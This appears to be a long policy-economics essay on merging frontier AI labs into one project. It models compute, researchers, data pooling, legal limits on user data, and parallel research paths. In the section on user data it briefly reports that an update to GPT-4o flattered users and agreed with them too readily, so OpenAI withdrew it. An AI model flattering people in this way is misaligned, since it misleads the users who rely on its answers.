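|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.7 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 2.1 times | 5 times |
| close to 0 | no increase | 5 times |

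The figures are for research effort, before λ reduces them. The third row uses the degree of complementarity in an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could speed up progress only about 30 times if compute stayed fixed. The value of σ greatly affects the results of pooling only one input, such as through a lease of chips, but it doesn't affect the last column.

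An important exception arises if Whitfill and Wu's second version is right and progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments. That number depends on research compute divided by the size of the final training run. A merged project that made both five times larger could run no more of these experiments than a single lab does now, and with σ at zero its extra researchers would add nothing. It would have a bigger model but would not find better algorithms any faster. To speed up its research, it would have to keep its final runs smaller than its chips allowed, giving up some of the advantage of pooling chips.

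The weights also matter when only one input grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a lab spends efficiently, an input's share of the cost also indicates how much research would respond to a small increase in that input. If we give people a weight of one third instead of one half, 3.5 times the experiment compute initially makes algorithmic progress 1.52 times as fast, up from the earlier estimate of 1.37. So extra compute may be somewhat more valuable than the earlier calculation assumed, and extra people somewhat less valuable.

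### When AI systems do the research

Labs now use their own models for a growing part of this work. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model put the figure at roughly four times. The company also said that each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, consider the upward trend clear but the sizes hard to interpret. The productivity gains are self-reported, and an increase in code doesn't imply a proportional increase in research.

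Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that how much AI can speed up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks. Tadepalli builds a similar model of AI research, in which AI can do some tasks and only people can do the rest. The relevant compute is the inference used to run the automated researchers. If AI can do half the tasks, even an unlimited supply of it would raise research output only about sixfold over what people achieve alone. If AI can do 90 percent of them, the limit is several hundredfold.

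We can use his formula to see what pooling would add at each stage. For the figures below, we assume that the AI systems initially do ten times as much work as the human researchers.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Five times the people | Five times the inference compute for research | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 times | 1.2 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 1.4 times | 3.8 times | 5 times |

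In the model, when half the tasks are automated, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, so a merger's researchers are worth much more than its chips. When nine-tenths are automated, the chips are worth more, and a government might get most of the merger's benefit by giving one lab more compute and leaving the other labs' staff where they are. However, the model leaves out the compute used for experiments, and automated researchers need chips to test their ideas just as people do.

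The last tenth of the work could also remain valuable for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI systems may lack "taste", the ability to choose a promising question. If AI systems do lack it, a merged project would gain mainly from more people with good taste, and would have less need for the engineers who now write and fix code.

A merger would have a larger effect if AI research began to accelerate by itself, without more people or chips. Tadepalli finds that this requires AI to keep taking over human tasks fast enough, and the amount of automated research per unit of compute to grow fast enough. He measures both as returns, which must each exceed one. He estimates returns of 3.45 for the spread of automation but only 1.07 for research per unit of compute, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for the second estimate. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent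 of his simulations.

Cunningham and colleagues are more doubtful that the acceleration can sustain itself yet. They roughly estimate that a one-point gain on Epoch's Capabilities Index would have to make AI research 15 percent more productive for that to happen. Since coding agents arrived, the figure has been about 9 percent, though it seems to be rising.

Tadepalli's condition does not include the number of researchers or chips, so merging the labs could bring an acceleration forward but could not start one that would otherwise never happen. The condition does include the exponent λ, and the efficiency return is proportional to it. If a merger made research harder to coordinate and lowered λ by only 7 percent, the central estimate would fall from 1.07 to just under one, and the acceleration would die out. The estimate is far too uncertain to support such a precise forecast, but if automated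 research really is this close to the threshold, the harm from poor coordination could outweigh the benefit of the merger's extra people and chips.

### If the government were the employer

A private merger could keep almost everyone, but security rules might exclude some researchers from a state project. The United States grants security clearances only to its own citizens, with narrow exceptions, and the background investigation can take months. Many AI researchers came from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of researchers who published at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that, among the top researchers at American institutions, about as many had earned their first degree in China as in the United States. Some have since become citizens, so the share who could not get a clearance is smaller, but the labs do not publish it.

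Governments can bend these rules. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the construction of the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project in 1942. A modern project could also limit classified work to a small group, such as the few hundred people in Aschenbrenner's proposed core team, and let the others work on unclassified problems. But this would restrict the free exchange of results, which is a main reason for merging.

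Pay is probably a smaller obstacle than it looks. The main civil-service scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while an early-career researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns roughly $350,000. The gap is much wider at the top, since jhallard estimates that a researcher in the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one in the 75th. But the scale doesn't cover contractors, who run nuclear weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos and employ the scientists there. The Commission's programme would work through contracts with AI companies, so researchers could keep their present employer and salary. Congress also lets a few agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, set their own pay. Contractors' staff still need clearances for classified work, though, and Schneier and Sanders want civil-service pay as a matter of principle.

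Suppose a third of the researchers did not join the merged lab, but it kept all the chips. With λ at one half and equal weights for people and compute, research would proceed about 10 percent more slowly than with the full staff. If people were the only bottleneck, it would be 18 percent slower, and if experiments were the bottleneck, there would be no loss. These figures assume that the people who leave are of average ability. Researchers with the most job offers are the most likely to leave, and they may also be the hardest to replace.

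Money may not decide whether researchers stay. jhallard says that a surprising number of the core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and care more about the mission, their standing and interesting problems. He imagines a lab under government pressure, where three or four important people, probably senior safety researchers, leave in the first month, though he doesn't expect a mass walkout. Those who remain work fewer late nights and write more memos to protect themselves, and work that the government forces on the lab takes twice as long as usual. A merger the labs had agreed to would presumably cause less resentment.

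A sense of mission can also help a public project attract researchers. OpenAI hired excellent researchers as a non-profit, before it could offer them much chance of getting rich, and some people who would never join a weapons programme might join a project that credibly promised to serve the public. But it would be difficult to write a promise that suited everyone. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI because they disagreed with its leaders about safety, and a merger would put the two groups back under one management.

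## What would combining the data add?

A merged project could copy every lab's data to all of its teams, whereas a chip can do only one job at a time. But teams would benefit only from data they didn't already have. The labs probably have similar collections of web text, but each has its own private records of what users asked and how people rated the answers. These records are also the hardest data for another lab to reuse, for both technical and legal reasons.

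### What the labs hold

| Kind of data | Where it enters training | Probable overlap between labs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text and public code | Pre-training | Large |
| Licensed archives and bought books | Mostly pre-training | Moderate |
| User conversations and agent logs | Post-training | Very small |
| Human-feedback data | Post-training | Very small |
| Tasks with automatic scoring | Reinforcement learning | Moderate |

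Agent logs record what a model did while using tools, for example, which files it edited to fix a program. An automatically scored task is a problem paired with a program that checks the answer, such as a coding exercise with its tests.

The overlaps in the table are rough judgements, because the labs disclose little. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), material from GitHub, licensed and private datasets, physical texts the company acquired, user chats, coding sessions, preference data and synthetic data. The text alone comes to more than 10 trillion tokens. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes similar sources for the Gemini 3 Pro family, plus audio and video, which Anthropic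 did not use for Opus 5. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is shorter and mentions public data, data from partners, synthetic data, and material from its users and human trainers.

The labs' summaries of their training data are too vague for anyone to calculate how much the data overlaps. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, large developers must list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped. But Google and Anthropic name only broad categories of site. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades the summaries from A+ to F in its *GPAI Training Transparency* project. The five big American labs' summaries mostly get a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness.

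Anyone can download Common Crawl, and the labs' own crawlers visit many of the same public sites. The labs differ more in how they filter this text than in which text they have. Data from the large platforms is an exception, because Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and SpaceXAI has the posts on X. OpenAI says it lacks the large body of data that larger companies have collected over decades. A merger might therefore help OpenAI more than it would help Google.

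### Twice as much text

The Chinchilla scaling law gives a first estimate of how much extra text would lower a model's loss. The part of the loss that depends on data is proportional to 1 / D^0.28, where D is the number of training tokens, so doubling D cuts this part by about 18 percent. For the earlier example of a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, doubling the data would lower the total loss from 1.801 to 1.788.

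Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They put the exponent at 0.3658 (standard error 0.02), compared with an unrounded 0.2849 in the original. With their exponent, doubling the text cuts the data part of the loss by 22 percent, more than the original exponent implies. But the data part is smaller under their formula. At 20 trillion tokens it is only 0.028, so a merger that doubled the text would reduce the total loss by 0.006, less than half as much as the original formula implies. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the evidence, since the original experiments used at most 500 billion tokens.

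The gain from merging five labs depends on how much of each lab's text the others lack. Suppose each lab has the same amount of text, and all five already have any text that isn't unique to one of them.

| Share of each lab's text that no other lab has | Distinct text after merging | Cut in data part of loss, exponent 0.28 | Cut with exponent 0.3658 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 times | 9% | 12% |
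| 25% | 2 times | 18% | 22% |
| 50% | 3 times | 26% | 33% |
| 100% | 5 times | 36% | 44% |

For web text, the first two rows seem the most realistic. However, the formula treats every token as equally useful, and text that only one lab has may be much better than average (such as scanned books) or much worse (such as pages the other labs threw away).

### Using the same text again

The table exaggerates the benefit because it compares training on more text with stopping when the text runs out. Labs can instead train on the same text several times, and each complete pass is called an epoch.

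Most developers of large language models avoided repeating training data until 2023. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) cited a forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, and tested how much repetition would hurt performance. They trained more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters. One of the largest was trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Adding Python code also helped make up for limited text, even on tests that involved no programming.

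Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text replaces:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R / R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Two epochs on the same text count as much as 1.97 epochs of fresh text, four count as much as 3.7, and 16 count as much as about 10.5. Further repetition adds little, and the total never exceeds the equivalent of 16 fresh epochs.

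Suppose a lab wants to train on 80 trillion tokens but has only 20 trillion, so it needs four epochs. If a merger doubles its distinct text to 40 trillion tokens, it needs only two. By the formula, the training run is then equivalent to one on 79 trillion fresh tokens instead of 74 trillion. The data part of the loss falls by less than 2 percent, rather than by 18 percent.

More recent work finds repeated data somewhat less useful. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of up to 361 million parameters on repeated text and compared each directly with models trained on fresh text. A token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about five epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300. In a separate test with a billion distinct tokens, repeated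 tokens were worth an average of 0.59 to 0.81 of a fresh one over four epochs, depending on model size. With these values, the merger in the example would cut the data part of the loss by about 4 to 9 percent.

Based on the two studies, the merged text would help about as much as 7 to 50 percent more compute. A leading lab whose effective compute grows twelvefold a year gains that much in nine days to two months.

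Combining data would help more if compute kept growing faster than the supply of text. If training compute quadruples every year and labs divide it evenly between bigger models and more tokens, they need twice as many tokens each year. A lab that now trains on its text once would reach four epochs in two years and eight in three. Doubling its distinct text would delay each of these by a year. Chai and Xiong also found that, with a fixed amount of text, a larger model or another epoch eventually makes the loss worse.

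But part of that increase may come from the training recipe. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) avoided it by training several models and combining their predictions (ensembling). On 100 million tokens, their recipe reduced perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by 14 percent compared with earlier recipes, and additional compute kept helping. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that combining repetition, ensembling, larger models and stronger regularisation (which discourages memorisation) can match a standard recipe with 5.17 times less data. That would roughly equal the benefit of merging five labs whose data did not overlap at all. But the experiment used 200 million tokens, and Anthropic trains on at least 50,000 times as many. These methods need more compute per token. A project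 with a large pool of chips could supply it, and would then have less need for a large pool of text.

### Synthetic data

Labs can also generate text with their own models. Google used the Gemini 3 models for this, according to its summary, and Anthropic used some models it has never released. The simplest kind of synthetic data is a reworded version of existing text. In its 2025 report on the Kimi K2 model, Moonshot compared training ten times on the same factual text with training once on each of ten reworded versions. The reworded versions led to 29 percent accuracy on a test of short factual questions, compared with 24 percent for the repeated text.

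Rewording text helps a model absorb facts but does not supply new ones. Where a program can check the results, as in mathematics and coding, a lab can generate many attempts and keep the correct ones, including solutions that nobody had written down. Without such a filter, errors can accumulate. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. Later experiments by other researchers largely avoided this problem by keeping the original human text in the training data.

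Synthetic data reduces the value of pooling ordinary text, since each lab can generate more of its own. But a merger would still let the teams distil one another's models.

### Feedback on another model's answers

Human-feedback data do not transfer between models as easily as web text, because people rated the answers of one company's model at one point in its development. A different model makes different mistakes, so many of the old ratings would correct faults it doesn't have and leave its own uncorrected.

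Each lab's raters also followed that lab's own guidelines. If Anthropic's raters mark down a confident answer to a medical question and another lab's raters reward it, a model trained on both sets of ratings gets contradictory feedback. The merged project would have to choose one policy and discard or relabel the ratings that conflict with it.

Training data are "on-policy" if they come from the model being trained and "off-policy" otherwise. *CroCo* (2026) compares the two using direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair over the rejected one. When the researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter model EuroLLM on answers from a smaller model, Aya, its scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. EuroLLM did better when trained on its own answers, winning in 10 of 14 settings. Aya also did well when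 trained on its own answers, so the researchers concluded that the source of the answers mattered more than their quality.

The disadvantage varies by task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that on-policy data work best for mathematics and coding, where answers are right or wrong, while off-policy data work better for creative writing and personal recommendations. A mixture beat either kind alone. This is moderately encouraging for a merger, which would supply much off-policy data. But the companies' guidelines probably differ most on matters of taste, where off-policy data work better.

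Labs can get more out of old ratings by using them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer and can score a new model's answers. More ratings make reward models more accurate, but the gains are small. In a 2020 OpenAI study of text summaries by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, doubling the number of human comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8. If the same rate held, combining five equal and fully compatible collections of ratings would raise accuracy by about 2.5 points over using just one.

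When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, its researchers collected more than a million comparisons of model responses and added public datasets that other groups had gathered for other models. They saw no harm from the public data and kept it because it might help the reward model generalize better. But they also found that a reward model soon became less accurate unless they kept adding ratings of the latest version of Llama. A merged project would have the same problem with its inherited ratings, but it could ask all five labs' raters to work on one new model, and the new ratings would probably be more useful than the old ones.

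Tasks with automatic scoring should transfer better, because the checker can score any model's attempts, but their difficulty still has to match the model's ability. In methods such as GRPO, which compare several attempts at the same problem, a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A collection built for a weaker model would therefore contain many tasks that are now too easy. The labs' collections would also overlap, since all labs can use public mathematics problems and outside companies sell similar tasks to several labs. Even so, the harder private tasks may be the most useful data a merger could combine, because they are expensive to build and work without new human ratings.

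### Does user data make models better?

Hundreds of millions of people use the labs' products, and their conversations show where models fail. OpenAI says user data help it understand people's needs and improve its models, but doesn't say by how much. No frontier lab seems to have published a comparison of the same model trained with and without user conversations.

Cursor, which makes programming software, has reported a gain for a narrower product, its Tab model, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types. In 2025 the company trained the model by reinforcement learning on whether users accepted or rejected its suggestions. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The training needed data from the current version, so Cursor released new versions and collected fresh responses several times a day. An old archive of another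 product's suggestions could not have provided the same benefit.

Anthropic's history suggests that a lab can reach the frontier without training on ordinary user conversations. Until 2025 it trained on chats only if users submitted feedback, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, under that policy. Anthropic later changed the policy, so it evidently thought the chats were worth having, but it has improved so many other things since then that outsiders can't isolate the effect of the chats.

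User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept this behaviour in check. Pooling five labs' ratings would not solve this, because users of all five may prefer to hear that they are right.

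The labs' agent logs may be more valuable than their chats. The log of a long coding session contains a realistic task, the steps a model took and often whether the final program passed its tests. Another lab could discard those steps and have its own model try the task. But much of this work is done under business contracts that forbid training on it.

### What publishers, customers and users agreed to

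A contract for a licensed archive usually names the company that may use it. American courts generally hold that a company cannot transfer a non-exclusive copyright licence without the copyright owner's consent, and some kinds of merger count as a transfer. In *Cincom Systems v. Novelis* (2009), a federal appeals court found that Novelis had infringed copyright after an internal reorganisation moved a software licence to another company in the same group. Keeping each lab as a separate subsidiary might preserve its licences, but the other subsidiaries could still need permission to use the material.

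In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and use them for training. He noted that the company had not shared the scans with outsiders, so the ruling less clearly protects a lab that wants to share its scans.

The restrictions on business data are stricter. By default, OpenAI does not train on the inputs or outputs of business and API customers unless the customer chooses to share them. MacRumors reports that Anthropic's 2025 change also excluded its commercial services. A merger would not turn these records into training data, because neither lab had the right to train on them.

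Labs have more freedom with consumers' conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use them from 25 September unless people opted out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). But someone who let Anthropic use her chats did not necessarily agree to give them to Meta or a government agency. Establishing what each user agreed to could also take some work. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six developers it examined spread their rules across several documents beyond the main privacy policy.

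European data-protection law requires companies to collect personal data for stated purposes and not to use the data later in ways incompatible with those purposes. California allows a company to transfer personal data in a merger, but the new owner must notify people before it breaks any promises made to them when the data were collected.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has taken a similar position. In guidance quoted by Consumer Finance Monitor (2024), it warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and discloses this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The principle already applied to mergers in 2014, when Facebook bought WhatsApp and an FTC official told both companies to keep WhatsApp's earlier privacy promises or get users' explicit consent to break them.

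A settlement announced in March 2026 resolved FTC allegations that the dating service OkCupid had broken its own privacy policy by giving users' photos, locations and demographic details to Clarifai, an AI company in which one of OkCupid's founders had invested, according to Inside Privacy. The order forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). In earlier cases, the FTC has also made companies delete algorithms they built with improperly obtained data. Under a similar order, a merged project could have to discard a model that cost billions of dollars to train.

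### Which limits could a government override?

Congress could remove most of the domestic obstacles by exempting the project from the FTC's rules and overriding state privacy laws, including California's. Copyright would be an even smaller problem, because a federal statute already lets the government, its corporations and its authorised contractors use copyrighted works without permission, and the owners can sue only for compensation. The statute would not force a publisher to hand over an archive that no lab already had, but the government could offer to buy it.

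Congress could probably also cancel the clauses that forbid training on business data, since the Constitution's ban on laws impairing contracts applies only to the states. But the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it uses or discloses secrets it had promised to protect. Compensating thousands of companies for the use of their private source code could be very expensive. Courts also have not settled whether taking people's conversations on this scale for AI training would be an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment.

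An act of Congress would not exempt the project from European law. European regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover for serious breaches of data-protection rules, or order it to stop processing the data. They would have less power over an American government agency, but the EU could still keep the agency's products out of Europe.

Customers would be the hardest for the government to override. If banks and software companies learned that the project was training on their confidential work, many would move to a foreign or open model they could run on their own computers. The project would lose their revenue and new logs, and the old logs it kept would lose value as models changed.

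## What is lost when rival lines of research are merged?

A merged project could keep every lab's chips, researchers and files but lose variety in its research, because one management would decide what to try where five decide now. This loss matters most when nobody knows which method will work. The usual remedy is what economists call parallel paths, which means pursuing different approaches to the same problem at once until it becomes clear which is best. The idea dates from the 1950s, when economists at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, criticised the Air Force's weapons development as too centralised.

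### Nelson's fighter planes

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued that parallel projects make most sense when the technical advance is large, the best design is unclear, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. His 1961 article illustrates this with a new fighter plane, an example that Scherer (2011) goes through in detail in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

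Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is a poor one, which will also fly in the end but needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds n prototypes at once and develops the best of them, then on average

cost in $ million = 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ

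time in months = 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ

where 0.6ⁿ is the chance that all the designs are poor.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | $88 million | 51 months |
| 3 | $91 million | 46 months |
| 4 | $96 million | 44 months |
| 5 | $104 million | 42 months |

The second prototype saves money as well as time, because it makes the expensive outcome less likely. Beyond two, the Air Force has to pay more to get the plane sooner. Nelson supposed that each month saved was worth $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice. If a month were worth $10 million, the best number would be six.

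Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper strategy, in which the Air Force builds one prototype and builds another only if the first is poor. With up to three attempts in a row, the expected cost falls to $80 million but the expected time rises to 66 months. Parallel paths therefore mainly save time, so someone who wants a merged project to beat China should want it to pursue several paths at once.

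The benefit of each extra path also shrinks quickly. In the example, the second prototype saves seven months and the fifth saves less than two. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND's researchers saw little point in pursuing more than three or four paths.

In AI, small training runs serve as prototypes, and most cost very little compared with a frontier model. But small runs can mislead, and some methods show their value only at large scale. Prototypes of those methods are expensive, so Nelson's argument is weaker for them.

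### Five approaches or five copies

Suppose that five labs each try a different approach to some problem, and that each approach has a 20 percent chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

If all five labs try the same approach, and it works either for all of them or for none, the probability of success is still 20 percent, and the other four labs add at most a check on the result.

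Real labs are somewhere in between. They use different methods, but these may rest on a shared assumption, for example that more reinforcement learning will make AI agents reliable. A simple way to model this is to suppose that with probability c all five approaches succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two approaches is then c, and the chance of at least one success is

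0.2 × c + 0.67 × (1 − c)

| Correlation between approaches (c) | Chance that at least one of five works | Number of independent approaches with the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 5 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 2.6 |
| 0.75 | 32% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 20% | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of labs would have only a 60 percent chance. Adding another similar lab then helps less than having an existing lab try something different.

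Variety is especially valuable when a few results are worth far more than the rest. Scherer cites research in which the most profitable tenth of innovations brought in between 48 and 93 percent of the profits. He models this by simulating darts thrown at random at a board with 100 payoffs, most small and a few enormous. Of 100 darts, about 36 hit a payoff that an earlier dart has already claimed. He warns that more throws would be wasted this way if a single organisation made all the attempts but favoured certain broad approaches.

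The argument for variety assumes that each approach gets enough resources to have a real chance. Suppose that the five labs have 20 units of compute each, and that no approach can succeed with less than 40. All five labs would fail separately, but by merging they could pursue two approaches and have a 36 percent chance of success. If 20 units were enough, it would be better to pursue all five approaches. A merged project could also spend 5 units testing each approach first and put the remaining 75 into the most promising one, as Nelson would have recommended, if a small test gives some idea of which one that is.

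### What the Manhattan Project did

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a merged AI project, and it ran many parallel paths under one management. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which is hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. In May 1942 the committee in charge was considering three ways to separate uranium, as well as reactors. According to the Nuclear Museum, it could not pick the most promising method and recommended pursuing all four. James Conant, one of the programme's leaders, wrote that spring that anyone who dropped some of the methods might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". He was right to be cautious, since by Scherer's account the experts' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

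The project did the same with the design of the bomb. The Los Alamos laboratory gave priority to a gun that would fire one piece of fissile material into another, while a small group worked on implosion as a backup. In 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor had a spontaneous fission rate five times that of earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would have fizzled. The director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks, and the implosion bomb worked a year later. Without the backup, the plutonium programme might have been wasted.

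Single management also helped the project combine its rival uranium processes. Lenfle describes how the project at first treated them as competitors, then discovered in 1944 that it could run them in sequence, with each further enriching the uranium from the one before. Three competing firms might have reached the same arrangement by trading with each other, but probably not during a race.

However, the first process in that chain came from outside the project. The government's Uranium Committee considered thermal diffusion in 1940 and decided it was not worth pursuing, according to the official history, *The Manhattan Project*. The physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it for the Navy, which wanted nuclear power for submarines. President Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb programme, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the programme, was not up to date on the Navy's work until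 Oppenheimer wrote to him in April 1944, according to OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*. Groves then gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. The method was available when the bomb programme needed it, despite the committee's rejection, because the Navy had its own money and reasons to continue the work.

The project's leaders also cancelled its centrifuge program in November 1942. Reed's *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* finds that work continued until early 1944 and that engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at close to production speed. Centrifuges later became a common way to enrich uranium, but they might not have been ready before the end of the war, so their later success doesn't show that cancelling them was a mistake.

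A merged AI project could therefore keep parallel paths, but it might not have the Manhattan Project's reasons for doing so. Groves had plenty of money, feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and said time mattered more than cost. A project on Aschenbrenner's model, with trillions of dollars and a race against China, would be in a similar position. The public agencies that Schneier and Sanders propose would not be, because they are meant to save money by ending rival training runs.

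### One approval or several

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; final version 1986) makes the best-known theoretical argument that a single organisation would try fewer ideas. Sah and Stiglitz start from the fact that everyone who judges projects makes mistakes. In what they call a polyarchy, several people can each approve a project independently, so an inventor whom one firm turns down can go to another. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level of management approves it. If each evaluator approves a project with probability p, the chance that it goes ahead is p(2 − p) with two independent firms and p² with two levels of management. The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is never negative, so the independent firms accept more good projects and more bad ones.

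Suppose a researcher needs a large block of compute to test an unconventional idea for training a model. A research manager approves such an idea 40 percent of the time if it is good and 10 percent of the time if it is bad.

| Who has to approve the idea | Chance that a good idea goes ahead | Chance that a bad idea goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five independent labs | 92% | 41% |
| Either of two independent labs | 64% | 19% |
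| One manager | 40% | 10% |
| Two managers in turn | 16% | 1% |
| Three managers in turn | 6% | 0.1% |

Whether the good ideas are worth the extra bad ones depends on how common good ideas are, how much a good one gains and how much a bad one loses. If one idea in 20 is good, two independent labs do better than two managers in turn as long as a good idea gains at least seven times as much as a bad one loses. Small experiments easily meet this condition, since a good training method improves every later model, while a failed test ties up some chips for a few weeks. The answer is less obvious for an idea that needs a full training run.

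The table exaggerates the contrast, because evaluators adapt to the system they work in. Sah and Stiglitz point out that independent firms set stricter standards because other firms may already have rejected the projects they see, while managers in a hierarchy can be more lenient because someone else will check their decision. Even with this adjustment, independent firms do better in one of their examples whenever fewer than half of the available projects are good. An earlier version of the paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1984), calls the conditions that favour independent decisions more plausible.

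The table also assumes that the five labs judge ideas independently. Many of their research directors trained in the same few places and read the same papers, so they will often reject the same ideas. If all five always agreed, a good idea would have the same 40 percent chance as with one manager.

A merged project could copy the polyarchy by giving several research heads their own chips and letting each approve projects independently. Forethought notes that teams inside one project could still race each other. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ran Google Brain and DeepMind in a similar way for years, as separate labs. But a project's leaders can end such an arrangement at any time, as Alphabet did when it combined the two in 2023. In a project set up to end duplication, two teams working on the same problem would have to defend themselves at every budget review, and the team with the stranger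 approach would usually have fewer results to show.

### Finding the best-run lab

Labs differ in how well they are run as well as in what they try. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which fault to fix first, what tools to build and when to abandon a failing run. Outsiders cannot easily tell in advance which labs will make these decisions best, but it gradually becomes clear as the labs compete, and researchers, customers and investors move towards the better ones. Anthropic, for example, was started by people who left OpenAI, and it now rents a data centre from a less successful rival.

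This selection could have a large effect. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant near the bottom. Suppose AI labs vary somewhat less than that, with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The best of five would then be about 23 percent more productive than the average. By the earlier estimates, merging would raise the leading lab's useful research input by a factor of 1.2 to 2, which in the growth model speeds up algorithmic progress by 10 to 41 percent at first. If the leading lab were also the best run and the merged project had only average management, progress would be between 11 percent slower and 15 percent faster than before the merger. These figures leave out the benefit of larger training runs.

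The merged project could put the best lab's managers in charge. They might do well, though running five labs is a different job from running one. The harder problem would be noticing later that the project had become slow, without a comparable American rival. Athenarium's *Bureaucratic conniptions*, an essay on organisations, reports a further finding by Sah and Stiglitz that when managers choose their own successors, centralised systems are more likely to end up with mostly good managers or mostly bad ones.

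### Why rivals crowd together

All of this assumes that separate labs try different things, and Dasgupta and Maskin's *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* gives a reason to doubt it. In their model, two research teams each choose a project, and the more similar the projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the winner takes the whole reward. Under fairly general conditions, the teams choose projects that are more alike than is best for society.

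Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 1, and each can choose a popular approach with a 50 percent chance of working or an unusual one with a 30 percent chance. If both choose the popular approach, they succeed or fail together and split any prize, so each expects 0.25. If one lab switches to the unusual approach, it wins the whole prize when only its approach works and half when both do, so it expects 0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.225. Neither lab has a reason to switch, even though a switch by one would raise the chance that at least one lab succeeds from 50 to 65 percent. A merged project that cared only about success would move one team to the unusual approach.

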